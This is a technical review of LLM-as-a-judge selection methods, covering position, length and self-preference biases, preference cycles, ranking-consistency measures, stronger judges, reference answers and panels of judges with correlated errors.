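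Another limitation of the ranking error is that it weights every pair equally, while selection depends on the top candidate. In the HMMT problem with the answer 1/576, 45 of the 128 attempts were correct and 83 were incorrect, giving 3,735 pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt. If one incorrect attempt ranked first and everything else were in perfect order, the ranking error would be only 1.2%, but the system would return a wrong answer. A procedure with a lower ranking error can therefore select worse if its few errors involve the leading candidates.

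The split also describes the whole procedure, not just the judge. Buvanesh and colleagues found higher bias when a judge scored candidates in isolation than when the same judge compared them. On LiveCodeBench, comparing candidates in groups of eight gave higher bias than comparing them in smaller groups. A high squared bias therefore shows that a procedure keeps making the same errors, but doesn't identify their cause.

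### Similar or random opponents

The choice of opponents affects both bias and variance. Singh and colleagues pair candidates with similar scores because, under the Bradley–Terry model, close comparisons are the most informative. One comparison gives P(1 − P) of information about the difference between two strengths, where P is the chance that the first candidate wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for one with a 90% favorite. The theory of permanent errors also supports pairing close candidates, since an opponent helps to separate two neighbors in the ranking only if it lies between them.

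This argument is about learning the judge's ranking efficiently, which is useful only if that ranking is right. It also assumes that the scoring rule adjusts for opponents' strength, which V1-Infer's rule does not. The differences between candidates' scores therefore shrink when the leaders mostly meet one another, which cancels some of the information gained from close matches.

The evidence for pairing similar opponents is that V1-Infer solved five more of the 131 LiveCodeBench problems than random pairing did. Even if the methods differed on only those five problems, the most favorable case for V1-Infer, a two-sided sign test would give about a 6% probability of a split at least that lopsided arising by chance. The evidence would be weaker if each method had also solved problems that the other missed.

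Buvanesh and colleagues compared V1-Infer with a version of SCORPIO that puts only two candidates in each call, to keep group size from affecting the result. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, random pairing reduced variance faster on both HMMT and LiveCodeBench. Pairing similar opponents gave lower bias on LiveCodeBench, but random pairing gave lower bias on HMMT. At higher budgets, random pairing had a similar or lower ranking error. Pairing may not account for all of these differences, because SCORPIO averages ratings while V1-Infer weights wins by their margin.

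Similar pairing could lower bias by changing which of the judge's preferences count. An incorrect program that easily beats weak candidates but usually loses to correct ones benefits from random opponents, since it collects easy wins. Pairing it with other leaders gives it more of the comparisons it tends to lose. The effect reverses if the judge is wrong specifically when it compares the leaders, because similar pairing then repeats the misleading comparisons that random opponents would dilute. Which schedule has less bias therefore depends on which comparisons the judge gets wrong, and this may be why the results differ between mathematics and code.

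The case for random opponents is stronger when the aim is a stable ranking of the whole pool, because Buvanesh and colleagues saw variance fall faster with random opponents on both benchmarks, averaged over 20 runs. For choosing a single answer, the advantage that Singh and colleagues report could be real at a small budget, but it did not last. At larger budgets on LiveCodeBench, with 128 candidates per problem, Buvanesh and colleagues found that V1-Infer, SCORPIO with groups of four, and isolated scoring all reached similar peak accuracy.

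## Order, style, self-preference and cycles as sources of consistent error

A judge may prefer the worse of two candidates because it comes first in the prompt, because it is longer, or because it resembles the judge's own writing. Extra rounds remove such an error only if its cause changes from call to call. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows which causes do. Write the log-odds that the judge prefers candidate i to candidate j as

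(q_i − q_j) + (s_i − s_j) ± b.

Here q is a candidate's quality, s is the advantage it gets from its length, style or origin, and b is the advantage of being shown first. The last sign is plus when i comes first and minus when j does. Shuffling the order reverses that sign in about half of the calls. The schedule doesn't change s, which a candidate keeps in every call, whoever the opponent is.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described position bias, length bias and self-preference in early model judges, but its data were too limited to establish self-preference. Newer studies have measured all three much more carefully.

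### Position bias and shuffled order

Suppose a judge without position bias would prefer the better of two programs 70% of the time. Now suppose position bias makes the judge pick the first of two equal programs 80% of the time. The better program then wins 90% of the calls when it is shown first, but only 37% when it is shown second. If the system always shows it second, extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

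With a shuffled order, the better program wins 64% of the calls, so a majority vote over enough calls ranks the pair correctly. Because of the bias, reaching the same certainty takes about 2.4 times as many votes as an unbiased judge would need. The factor falls to 1.7 if exactly half of the calls use each order, because random variation in the order then adds no noise. In this model, balancing the order pulls the win rate toward 50% but never reverses a preference.

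If a judge always picks the program shown first, and each program comes first equally often, the pair stays at 50–50 however many calls the system makes. Comparisons with other opponents can still separate the two programs, but only if the judge responds to their content in those comparisons.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. They showed each judge the same pairs in both orders and recorded how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, this difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

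Qwen 3 8B also gave the most consistent judgments on repeated calls of any judge tested for this, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. A developer who repeats its calls in one fixed order will therefore see almost perfect stability and learn nothing about the bias. The setup favored stability because Norman and colleagues ran all the judges at temperature 0 and switched off built-in reasoning where available.

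A low average position bias can also hide a lot of order dependence. A judge that always picks the answer shown first on half of the close pairs, and always picks the one shown second on the other half, has no position bias on average, yet its verdict flips on every close pair when the order is swapped. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the verdict, captures this as well as a consistent preference for one position. In the same study, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

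Flip rates are much higher when the candidates are nearly alike. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, all to the same length budget, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of the pairs. The favored position depended on the layout of the prompt, and in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, it was the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favored the second summary when the article came last and, far more strongly, the first summary when the article came first. A judge's measured position bias may therefore change if a developer rearranges the prompt.

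Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that decides the verdict when the judge detects little difference in quality. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of political-science data, supports this for JEV, a different judge that it compares with language models. When JEV gave its choice a probability below 50%, swapping the order changed the winner in 36.6% of pairs. Swapping changed the winner in 1.4% of pairs when the probability was between 70% and 85%, and in none of the 12,103 pairs above 95%. The least certain fifth of pairs accounted for about 84% of the changes.

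A judge with severe position bias may still produce a usable ranking if flips mostly affect close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Gemma 3 4B judged which of two school texts was easier to understand. It kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs, because it nearly always chose the first text when unsure. Yet with both orders combined, its ranking of 200 texts had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, close to the 0.69 reached by GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs. Gemma was more consistent on pairs of very different texts, and those pairs were enough to produce most of the order.

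This is less reassuring for a system that must return one answer. The correlation covers the whole list, and Gemma could not sort the texts in the middle. A correct program and an incorrect one may differ by a single character. A judge that misses the difference treats them as nearly equal, although the choice between them decides whether the user gets a working program.

Allowing ties can stop position from deciding such pairs. Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" and had it reflect on each criterion before its verdict. Together, these changes reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65% in every combination of judge and layout. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with older judges, found that a tie option alone made position bias worse. The reflection step or the newer models may explain the difference. A tie leaves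 the pair undecided, so allowing ties can remove a false preference but adds no information about which item is better.

### Length and style follow the candidate

With the order of the two programs now perfectly balanced, the judge prefers the correct program 70% of the time when both are equally long. If the incorrect program has long explanatory comments that multiply its odds of winning by 3.5, the correct program's odds drop from 7:3 to 2:3, and it wins only 40% of the calls. More votes make the wrong verdict more certain, and new opponents don't help, because the comments give the incorrect program the same advantage against each of them.

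The size of the length effect depends heavily on the task. When Zarei and colleagues compared the models' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then set a target of 10% of the article's length, and a program sent each draft back for revision until its word count was within a tenth of that target. After these revisions, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average difference between winner and loser was about one word.

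The study shows that judges' preferences correlate with summary length. But it had no reference verdicts, so the drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure how often length made judges choose the worse summary. A longer summary can contain more of the article's facts, in which case the judge may be right to prefer it. The revisions may also have changed more than the length.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn against generalizing, since they used one prompt and one measure. A correlation near zero can also arise if a judge favors long answers to some questions and short answers to others, and a single tournament involves just one question. Together, the two results suggest that developers can no longer assume length bias in model judges or rule it out,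 and have to measure it on the kind of candidates they want to rank.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

A strong model may choose its own answers simply because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule out this explanation by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

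Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The study counted a choice only if the judge picked its own answer both times. It then subtracted the rate at which the same judge picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. This baseline removes the effect of order and of how decisive the judge is in general.

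Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. The difference, +0.307, is its self-preference score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, because it chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero.

Being a better judge did not make a model fairer. LongCat had the highest accuracy of all 20 models on pairs with a clear difference in quality (87%) and also the strongest self-preference. A self-preference score near zero can come from an inability to judge. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it almost never picked the same answer in both orders, whether or not the answer was its own. Position decided nearly all its verdicts, so self-preference could not show up in them.

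These scores depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as equal in quality. The two models' scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. When human experts grouped a deliberately difficult set of answers by quality, they agreed with the models on whether two answers were equal for 79.8% of pairs. Some of the measured self-preference may therefore be a real difference in quality that the two scoring models did not detect, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

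Self-preference causes the most trouble in pools that mix several models' answers, where a judge like LongCat would move its own candidates up in every round. In self-verification, all the candidates come from the judge model, so a general preference for its own answers adds the same amount to every candidate's s and cancels out in each comparison. The judge could still favor the answers most typical of the model. If most of the model's attempts at a problem share a mistaken assumption, such as that the numbers in the HMMT problem exceed 1, a judge that tends to make the same assumption may rate those attempts higher in every call.

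Self-preference also seems to have a broader cause than a model recognizing its own text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that it depends on the style of the answers and on the data used in the judge's later training. A judge could then also favor answers from a different model with similar training, and Yang and colleagues could not fully separate this effect from a judge's preference for its own answers. GPT-OSS-120B both wrote and judged summaries for Zarei and colleagues, and overall it did not favor its own summaries more than the other judges did.

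Asking the judge a different question helps more than repeating the same one. Yang and colleagues had four models with strong self-preference pick the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average and by 69.9% for LongCat. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

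### How often preferences form cycles

A judge with a strong style preference still has a definite ranking, though a wrong one. A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which fits no ranking. This can happen when it judges different pairs on different features, for instance on speed when two programs differ noticeably in speed and on clarity when they don't. Neither the formula above nor the plain Bradley–Terry model can describe such a cycle.

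Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in judgments of chatbot answers. For each instruction, they compared the answers of three chatbots in pairs, averaged the judge's preferences over both orders and checked whether the three results were compatible with a ranking. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% of instructions failed the check when the chatbots differed widely in ability, and 8.45% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21% to 23% failed regardless of the gap in ability. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the weaker judge was not much better than chance. Position affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order changed nothing, so position bias was not the only cause.

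Both judges date from 2023. Studies published in 2026 give a wide range of figures, partly because they treat order flips differently. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pair Difficulty Matters* counted a verdict that flipped with the order as a tie, and none of its six small judges then produced a measurable share of strict cycles. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were triples in which the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. That pattern is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small to notice but the difference between A and C is not.

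Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the triples where a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. But in the settings with the strongest position bias, only 117 to 161 of the 800 triples passed that filter. The filter removes the close pairs, where cycles are most likely, so low rates found this way are weak evidence of how often cycles occur in a tournament that judges each pair once and keeps every verdict.

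Averages also hide large differences between inputs. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of all triples, depending on the judge. The typical document had none, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. On the worst document, 30.4% of the triples judged by Mistral Small were cycles, more than expected from coin tosses. A system that answers one question at a time can therefore have a coherent ranking for most questions and hardly any ranking for a few.

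### When the rest of the pool decides the winner

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time with probability 0.7. In a round robin, A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 30% of those with C, so its expected win rate is 50%. The same is true of B and C. Further rounds measure these equal win rates more precisely, and chance decides which one leads after any given number of rounds. A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't help, because it assigns all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair.

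Adding two copies of B to the pool puts A first, although the judge's preferences among A, B and C haven't changed. Each candidate now has four opponents. A meets three Bs and one C, so its win rate is (3 × 0.7 + 0.3)/4 = 0.6. If the judge chooses evenly between identical candidates, each B's win rate stays at 0.5 and C's falls to 0.4.

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
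| Two extra copies of B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two extra copies of C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Two extra copies of A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With a, b and c copies of the three candidates and n in total, the win rate of A is 0.5 + 0.2(b − c)/(n − 1), so it depends on how many more candidates A tends to beat than lose to. Real tournaments can contain such copies because language models often repeat the same answer. If a model keeps making one mistake, every candidate that the judge prefers to that mistake rises in the ranking, and every candidate that loses to it falls, including a correct one. Drawing more attempts from the model does not weaken the effect. GenCluster reduces it by entering one representative per group of identically behaving programs, so that a frequent mistake takes up one place in the tournament instead of dozens.

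In a knockout, the bracket can also determine the winner when the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. One candidate advances without a comparison while the other two meet. If A skips the first match, B beats C and then loses to A. With enough votes per match to make the judge's preference certain, the candidate that skips the first match always wins, so adding votes makes the outcome depend entirely on the draw.

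Rankings can depend on the opponents even without a strict cycle. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a single fixed opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between the chatbots contained no cycle, but the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent with one another. A round-robin ranking agreed better with human votes than the fixed-opponent ranking did.

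It is less clear whether cycles are a good warning sign. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 and an open judge model each compare the answers of 20 chatbots to many prompts. Prompts with more short cycles tended to give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. Discarding those prompts reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for the open judge, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse. The gain was modest and did not appear in every category of task. A system with only one problem to solve can't use this method, because it can't discard that problem.

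Gupta and Kumar instead tried to repair the cycles within a set of verdicts. For three of their four judges, the repaired ranking was no better than one based on simple win rate, probably because most documents had few cycles to repair.

### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ranking consistency. The coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), measures how free one set of verdicts is of cycles, while Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well the rankings from two separate runs agree.

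Calculating ζ requires only the number of wins w_i of each candidate in a full round robin without ties. A triple that is not a cycle has exactly one candidate that beats the other two. Candidate i fills this role in w_i(w_i − 1)/2 triples, so the number of cycles is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2.

The largest possible number of cycles among n responses, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient is ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cycles observed. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. In a large pool, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cycles. The JEV study included a full round robin of 80 responses, which had 639 cycles among 82,160 triples. T_max is 21,320 for 80 responses, so ζ is 0.970.

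τ is the difference between the number of candidate pairs that both runs put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Either measure can be high when the other is low. If a judge's verdicts follow a single order within each run, but that order is random and changes from run to run, its ζ is 1 and its τ is near 0. A judge that repeats the same cyclic verdicts in every run has a low ζ and a τ of 1.

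Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models judge people instead of answers. In each comparison, the model chose which of two households seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. Each run covered a random 40% of the pairs.

| Group | Llama 3 8B, ζ | τ | Qwen 2.5 7B, ζ | τ | DeepSeek-R1 8B, ζ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youths (561) | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.851 | 0.887 |
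| Families (698) | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.885 |
| Emergency patients (500) | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.897 | 0.839 | 0.896 |

Llama had the fewest cycles and Qwen the highest agreement between runs in all three groups and in a fourth, single adults. The differences in ζ are clear, but Qwen's lead in τ is tiny among youths and emergency patients, and each τ comes from just two runs. Only the result for families is therefore much evidence that Qwen's rankings are more stable.

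Adding comparisons raises τ but hardly changes ζ. In a simulation with 30 items and a known true order, Pokharel and colleagues increased the share of pairs judged from 20% to 100%. Agreement between runs (τ) rose from about 0.55 to 1, while the estimate of ζ stayed near 0.86. Agreement has to reach 1 when every pair is included, because both runs then use the same verdicts. With the real judges, τ also rose as the number of people and comparisons grew, while the share of cycles hardly changed. A rising τ during a tournament therefore shows that the ranking is settling, which would also happen with a bad judge.

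They conclude that if ζ is low, more data will not fix the problem. That is true if the extra data comes from judging more pairs once each, but not if it comes from repeated votes on the same pairs. Suppose a judge has no cyclic preferences and gets each pair right 80% of the time, independently. About 16% of triples will be cycles by chance, which gives a ζ of roughly 0.36 in a large pool. Taking the majority of 11 votes per pair raises ζ to about 0.95. For the judge with the 70% preferences between A, B and C, however, extra votes make the cycle more certain. Repeated votes therefore help distinguish accidental cycles from real ones.

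Ordinary tournaments contain too few complete triples for a good estimate of how often cycles occur. After ten random rounds with 128 candidates, the judge has compared all three pairs in only about 120 of the 341,376 triples. If 2% of triples are cycles, two or three of those 120 would be cycles. Pokharel and colleagues recommend estimating the rate from a small full round robin. With 30 candidates, it takes 435 comparisons and gives 4,060 complete triples.

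In their simulation, a higher ζ went with a more accurate ranking, but the simulated judge made only random errors around the true order. A real judge that always prefers the longer candidate would never produce a cycle and would give the same ranking in every run, so ζ and τ would both be 1, and the tournament would return the longest candidate in the pool. To detect this bias without an answer key, a developer has to change a candidate instead of adding rounds, for example by padding a program with useless comments and checking whether it beats the original.

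## Whether a better judge, more context or program execution raises the plateau

Padding a program with useless comments can expose a judge's consistent error, but removing the error requires changing the judge, the prompt or the evidence in the prompt. Each change also tests what causes the plateau. If a new judge levels off at a higher accuracy on the same candidates, the old plateau was caused by the old judge, not the problems or the candidate pool. If it levels off at the same accuracy, the cause is more likely something both judges share, such as missing information. This test works only if the candidates stay the same, because a better pool can raise selection accuracy without any improvement in judging.

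### A new judge for the same candidates

Buvanesh and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.5-4B's answers to the HMMT and LiveCodeBench problems. They compared the model's judgments of its own answers with those of four other judges: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B (a small Google model) and GPT-OSS-20B. Every judge scored the candidates in random groups of four for 20 rounds.

| Benchmark | Judge of Qwen3.5-4B's answers | Ranking error | Selection accuracy |
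|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | Qwen3.5-4B itself | 0.17 | 67.6% |
| HMMT | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.07 | 75.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.5-4B itself | 0.23 | 57.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.13 | 71.6% |

The old plateau was therefore largely a limit of Qwen3.5-4B as a judge. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-4B's squared bias was 0.18, more than GPT-OSS-20B's entire ranking error, so switching to GPT-OSS-20B reduced consistent error as well as noise. The 14.6-point gain means that, on net, GPT-OSS-20B ranked a correct program first for about one problem in seven where Qwen3.5-4B had ranked an incorrect one first. Qwen3.5-9B also had less bias and higher accuracy than Qwen3.5-4B on both benchmarks, so a better judge doesn't have to come from a different model family.

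GPT-OSS-20B may judge these answers better because it can solve more of the problems. In that case, it could also write the answers. When Singh and colleagues had it choose among 16 of its own programs for each of the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems, it reached 76.3%, more than when it chose among Qwen3.5-4B's programs. A stronger judge is most useful when the candidates have to come from another source, or when writing them takes much more compute than reading them.

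A judge can also improve the results of a model stronger than itself. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each Terminal-Bench V2 task five times and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, to choose one attempt. The chosen attempt succeeded on 86.5% of tasks. A single attempt succeeded on 83.1% on average (pass@1), and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% (pass@5), so the judge recovered 3.4 of the 9 points available. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, it recovered 2.1 of 8.3 points when choosing among one attempt each from three different models. Most of the gap remained in both cases, and because only one judge was tested, the results don't show how much of it a stronger judge would have closed.

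Two judges can also be equally biased and still make different mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same squared bias (0.17 and 0.18), but they disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs of a correct and an incorrect program. Qwen alone was right on 6.2% of all these pairs, and Gemma alone on 7.7%. Qwen misranked about 23% of pairs, so Gemma correctly ranked roughly a third of the pairs Qwen got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two judges would have disagreed on about 35% of pairs. Even a perfect rule for choosing which judge to trust on each pair would leave about 15% misranked, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B misranked on its own.

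### Recent judges on hard pairs

Researchers usually compare judges on pairs of answers where they already know which is better. A common choice is JudgeBench, whose main set has 350 pairs. *RTLC* (2026) reports that GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair and that an outside check, not human preference, determined which one is right. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, most with one good answer and three worse ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Random guessing scores 50% on JudgeBench and about 25% on those four-answer cases.

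Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on the 350 JudgeBench pairs and on 300 cases from RewardBench 2.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 65.6% | 72.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 87.8% |
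| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 88.5% |

A model small enough to run on a laptop, with reasoning turned on, roughly matched GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off, but it took a median of 117 seconds per judgment.

A judge that scores 95% on JudgeBench may find the right answer in fewer than 95% of tournaments. The benchmark's first set of pairs uses answers by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. On a second set of 270 pairs, with answers by a Claude model, four of the judges in the study scored 74% to 78%, compared with 81% to 85% on the GPT-4o pairs. In a tournament, the right answer also has to beat many rivals, and each additional wrong answer makes it more likely that one of them fools the judge.

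Letting a judge reason before it answers can improve its accuracy much more than combining several of its verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues compared the two methods on the hard chat pairs of the original RewardBench. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B was right on 60.1% of them. Combining several verdicts raised this to 61.7% at three times the computation, while reasoning raised it to 78.8% at less than twice the computation. For Qwen3-1.7B, combining verdicts lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 45.6%, while reasoning raised it to 60.1%. The ceiling therefore depends on both the model and how a developer uses it.

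The benefit of reasoning also varies among larger models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B a much better judge of proofs but made little difference for Gemini. In the same study, cheap judges were about as good as the best models at deciding whether a proof passes. The best models were slightly better at ordering proofs by quality, which is the task a tournament depends on. Their rank correlations with human marks were 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

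The best writer is also not always the best judge. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 models as judges of multi-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 had an Elo rating of 1,510, well below the 1,695 of Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model. A developer choosing a judge should therefore test candidates on pairs from the intended task instead of relying on a general leaderboard.

### Firmly wrong or unable to tell

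Two judges with 80% accuracy can need different fixes. One might always be right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the other 20%, while another might always be right on 60% and guess at random on the remaining 40%. More votes per pair won't make either more accurate. The second judge lacks information or the ability to use it, so program output or a clearer prompt could be enough. The first judge has a consistent error or bias that new evidence would have to overturn.

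*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a model that compares numerical representations of the texts instead of reasoning about them. It was right on 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs and 50.8% of the pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences in content. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance, so this model is an extreme case of a judge that can't tell which text is better.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. When both answers contained reasoning of similar length, accuracy was mostly between 50% and 70%. The same judges consistently preferred a structured but flawed argument to a short correct answer. Asking for both answers in the same format would remove the cue behind that preference, but the judges are often little better than chance at comparing such similar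 answers.

With an ordinary language model, repeating a call helps to distinguish the two problems, because only coin-toss verdicts change. This test fails for decision models such as Jev, which give a probability for each option in a single step, without writing any text. Subramanian sent 50 JudgeBench pairs to five of these models twice. Four repeated all their verdicts, and the fifth repeated 96% of them. Their accuracy was only 80% to 85%, so nearly all their errors would look firm to someone who saw only the verdicts.

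The probabilities are more informative. Subramanian used two decision models as first judges and sent the pairs with the least certain verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, sending 17% of the pairs matched the 91.7% accuracy of Opus judging every pair. On JudgeBench, sending 60% gave 92.3% accuracy, still 2.1 points below Opus alone. The first judges must therefore have made some of their JudgeBench errors in their more confident verdicts, and a system that checks only the doubtful pairs will miss those errors.

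### Rivals and reference answers in the prompt

Changing what the judge reads can raise the plateau even with the same model. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings of one wrong attempt at the HMMT problem averaged 9.95 out of 10 when it read the attempt alone and 2.60 when it read it beside three other attempts chosen at random. The judge was able to detect the mistake, but reading the attempt alone didn't prompt it to check. In the call that Buvanesh and colleagues reproduce, three of the four attempts gave the same wrong answer, and the judge gave each of them a 1 and the correct one a 10, so it was not just following the majority.

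That comparison helps only if the group includes a useful rival. With 45 correct attempts among 128, a wrong attempt has a 35% chance of meeting a correct one in a random pair, 73% in a group of four and 96% in a group of eight. If only five of the 128 were correct, the chances would be 4% in a pair and 11% in a group of four. Useful context from rivals is scarcest on problems where correct answers are rare, although a different wrong answer can sometimes make the judge look more closely.

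Bigger groups also make each call harder. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest this is why groups of eight had higher bias on LiveCodeBench, and they chose groups of four as a compromise. The best size probably depends on the judge and the length of the candidates, so a developer with much longer programs or a weaker model might do better with pairs.

A reference answer is a more direct kind of context. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 solve each problem once, with reasoning, then asked 14 decision models whether each candidate's final answer agreed with that solution. On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 reached 90% to 93% accuracy, and the reference raised Jev's accuracy from 82.3% to 91.4%. In a separate test with 16 candidates per problem, the decision models' top choice was correct 87% to 93% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.6's when it judged the candidates itself with reasoning (91.2%). The cost per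 problem was half a cent for Jev with a reference and more than eight cents for GPT-5.6.

Much of this improvement comes from GPT-5.6's ability to solve the problems. If the user only needs a final answer, the system could return the reference and skip the tournament. A wrong reference would also bias every comparison in the same way, so extra rounds could not correct the error.

A reference answer can make a judge less accurate when a question has no single right answer. On RewardBench 2, which includes tests of safety and of following instructions, the reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4% and that of DReX-Max, the best decision model there, from 87.0% to 81.8%. Many of those cases probably shouldn't be judged by whether the final answers agree.

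### Panels of judges

If different models make different mistakes, a panel could outvote each member's errors. The benefit depends on how often the members are wrong together. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors, with variance v, and every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

For n judges with independent errors, it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

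n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0, ten judges count as ten. With ρ = 1, they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

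9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 votes.

As the number of judges k grows, the number of effective votes n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Five of the judges gave 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

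People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kohli found about two effective votes on pairs of chatbot answers as well.

A panel still adds more than repeated votes from one judge. In the study by Yang, Hou and Yang, repeated votes by the same Qwen 3 model had an error correlation of at least 0.944 on LLMBar. By the same formula, any number of those votes is equivalent to at most 1.06 independent votes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests giving the next call to a different model.

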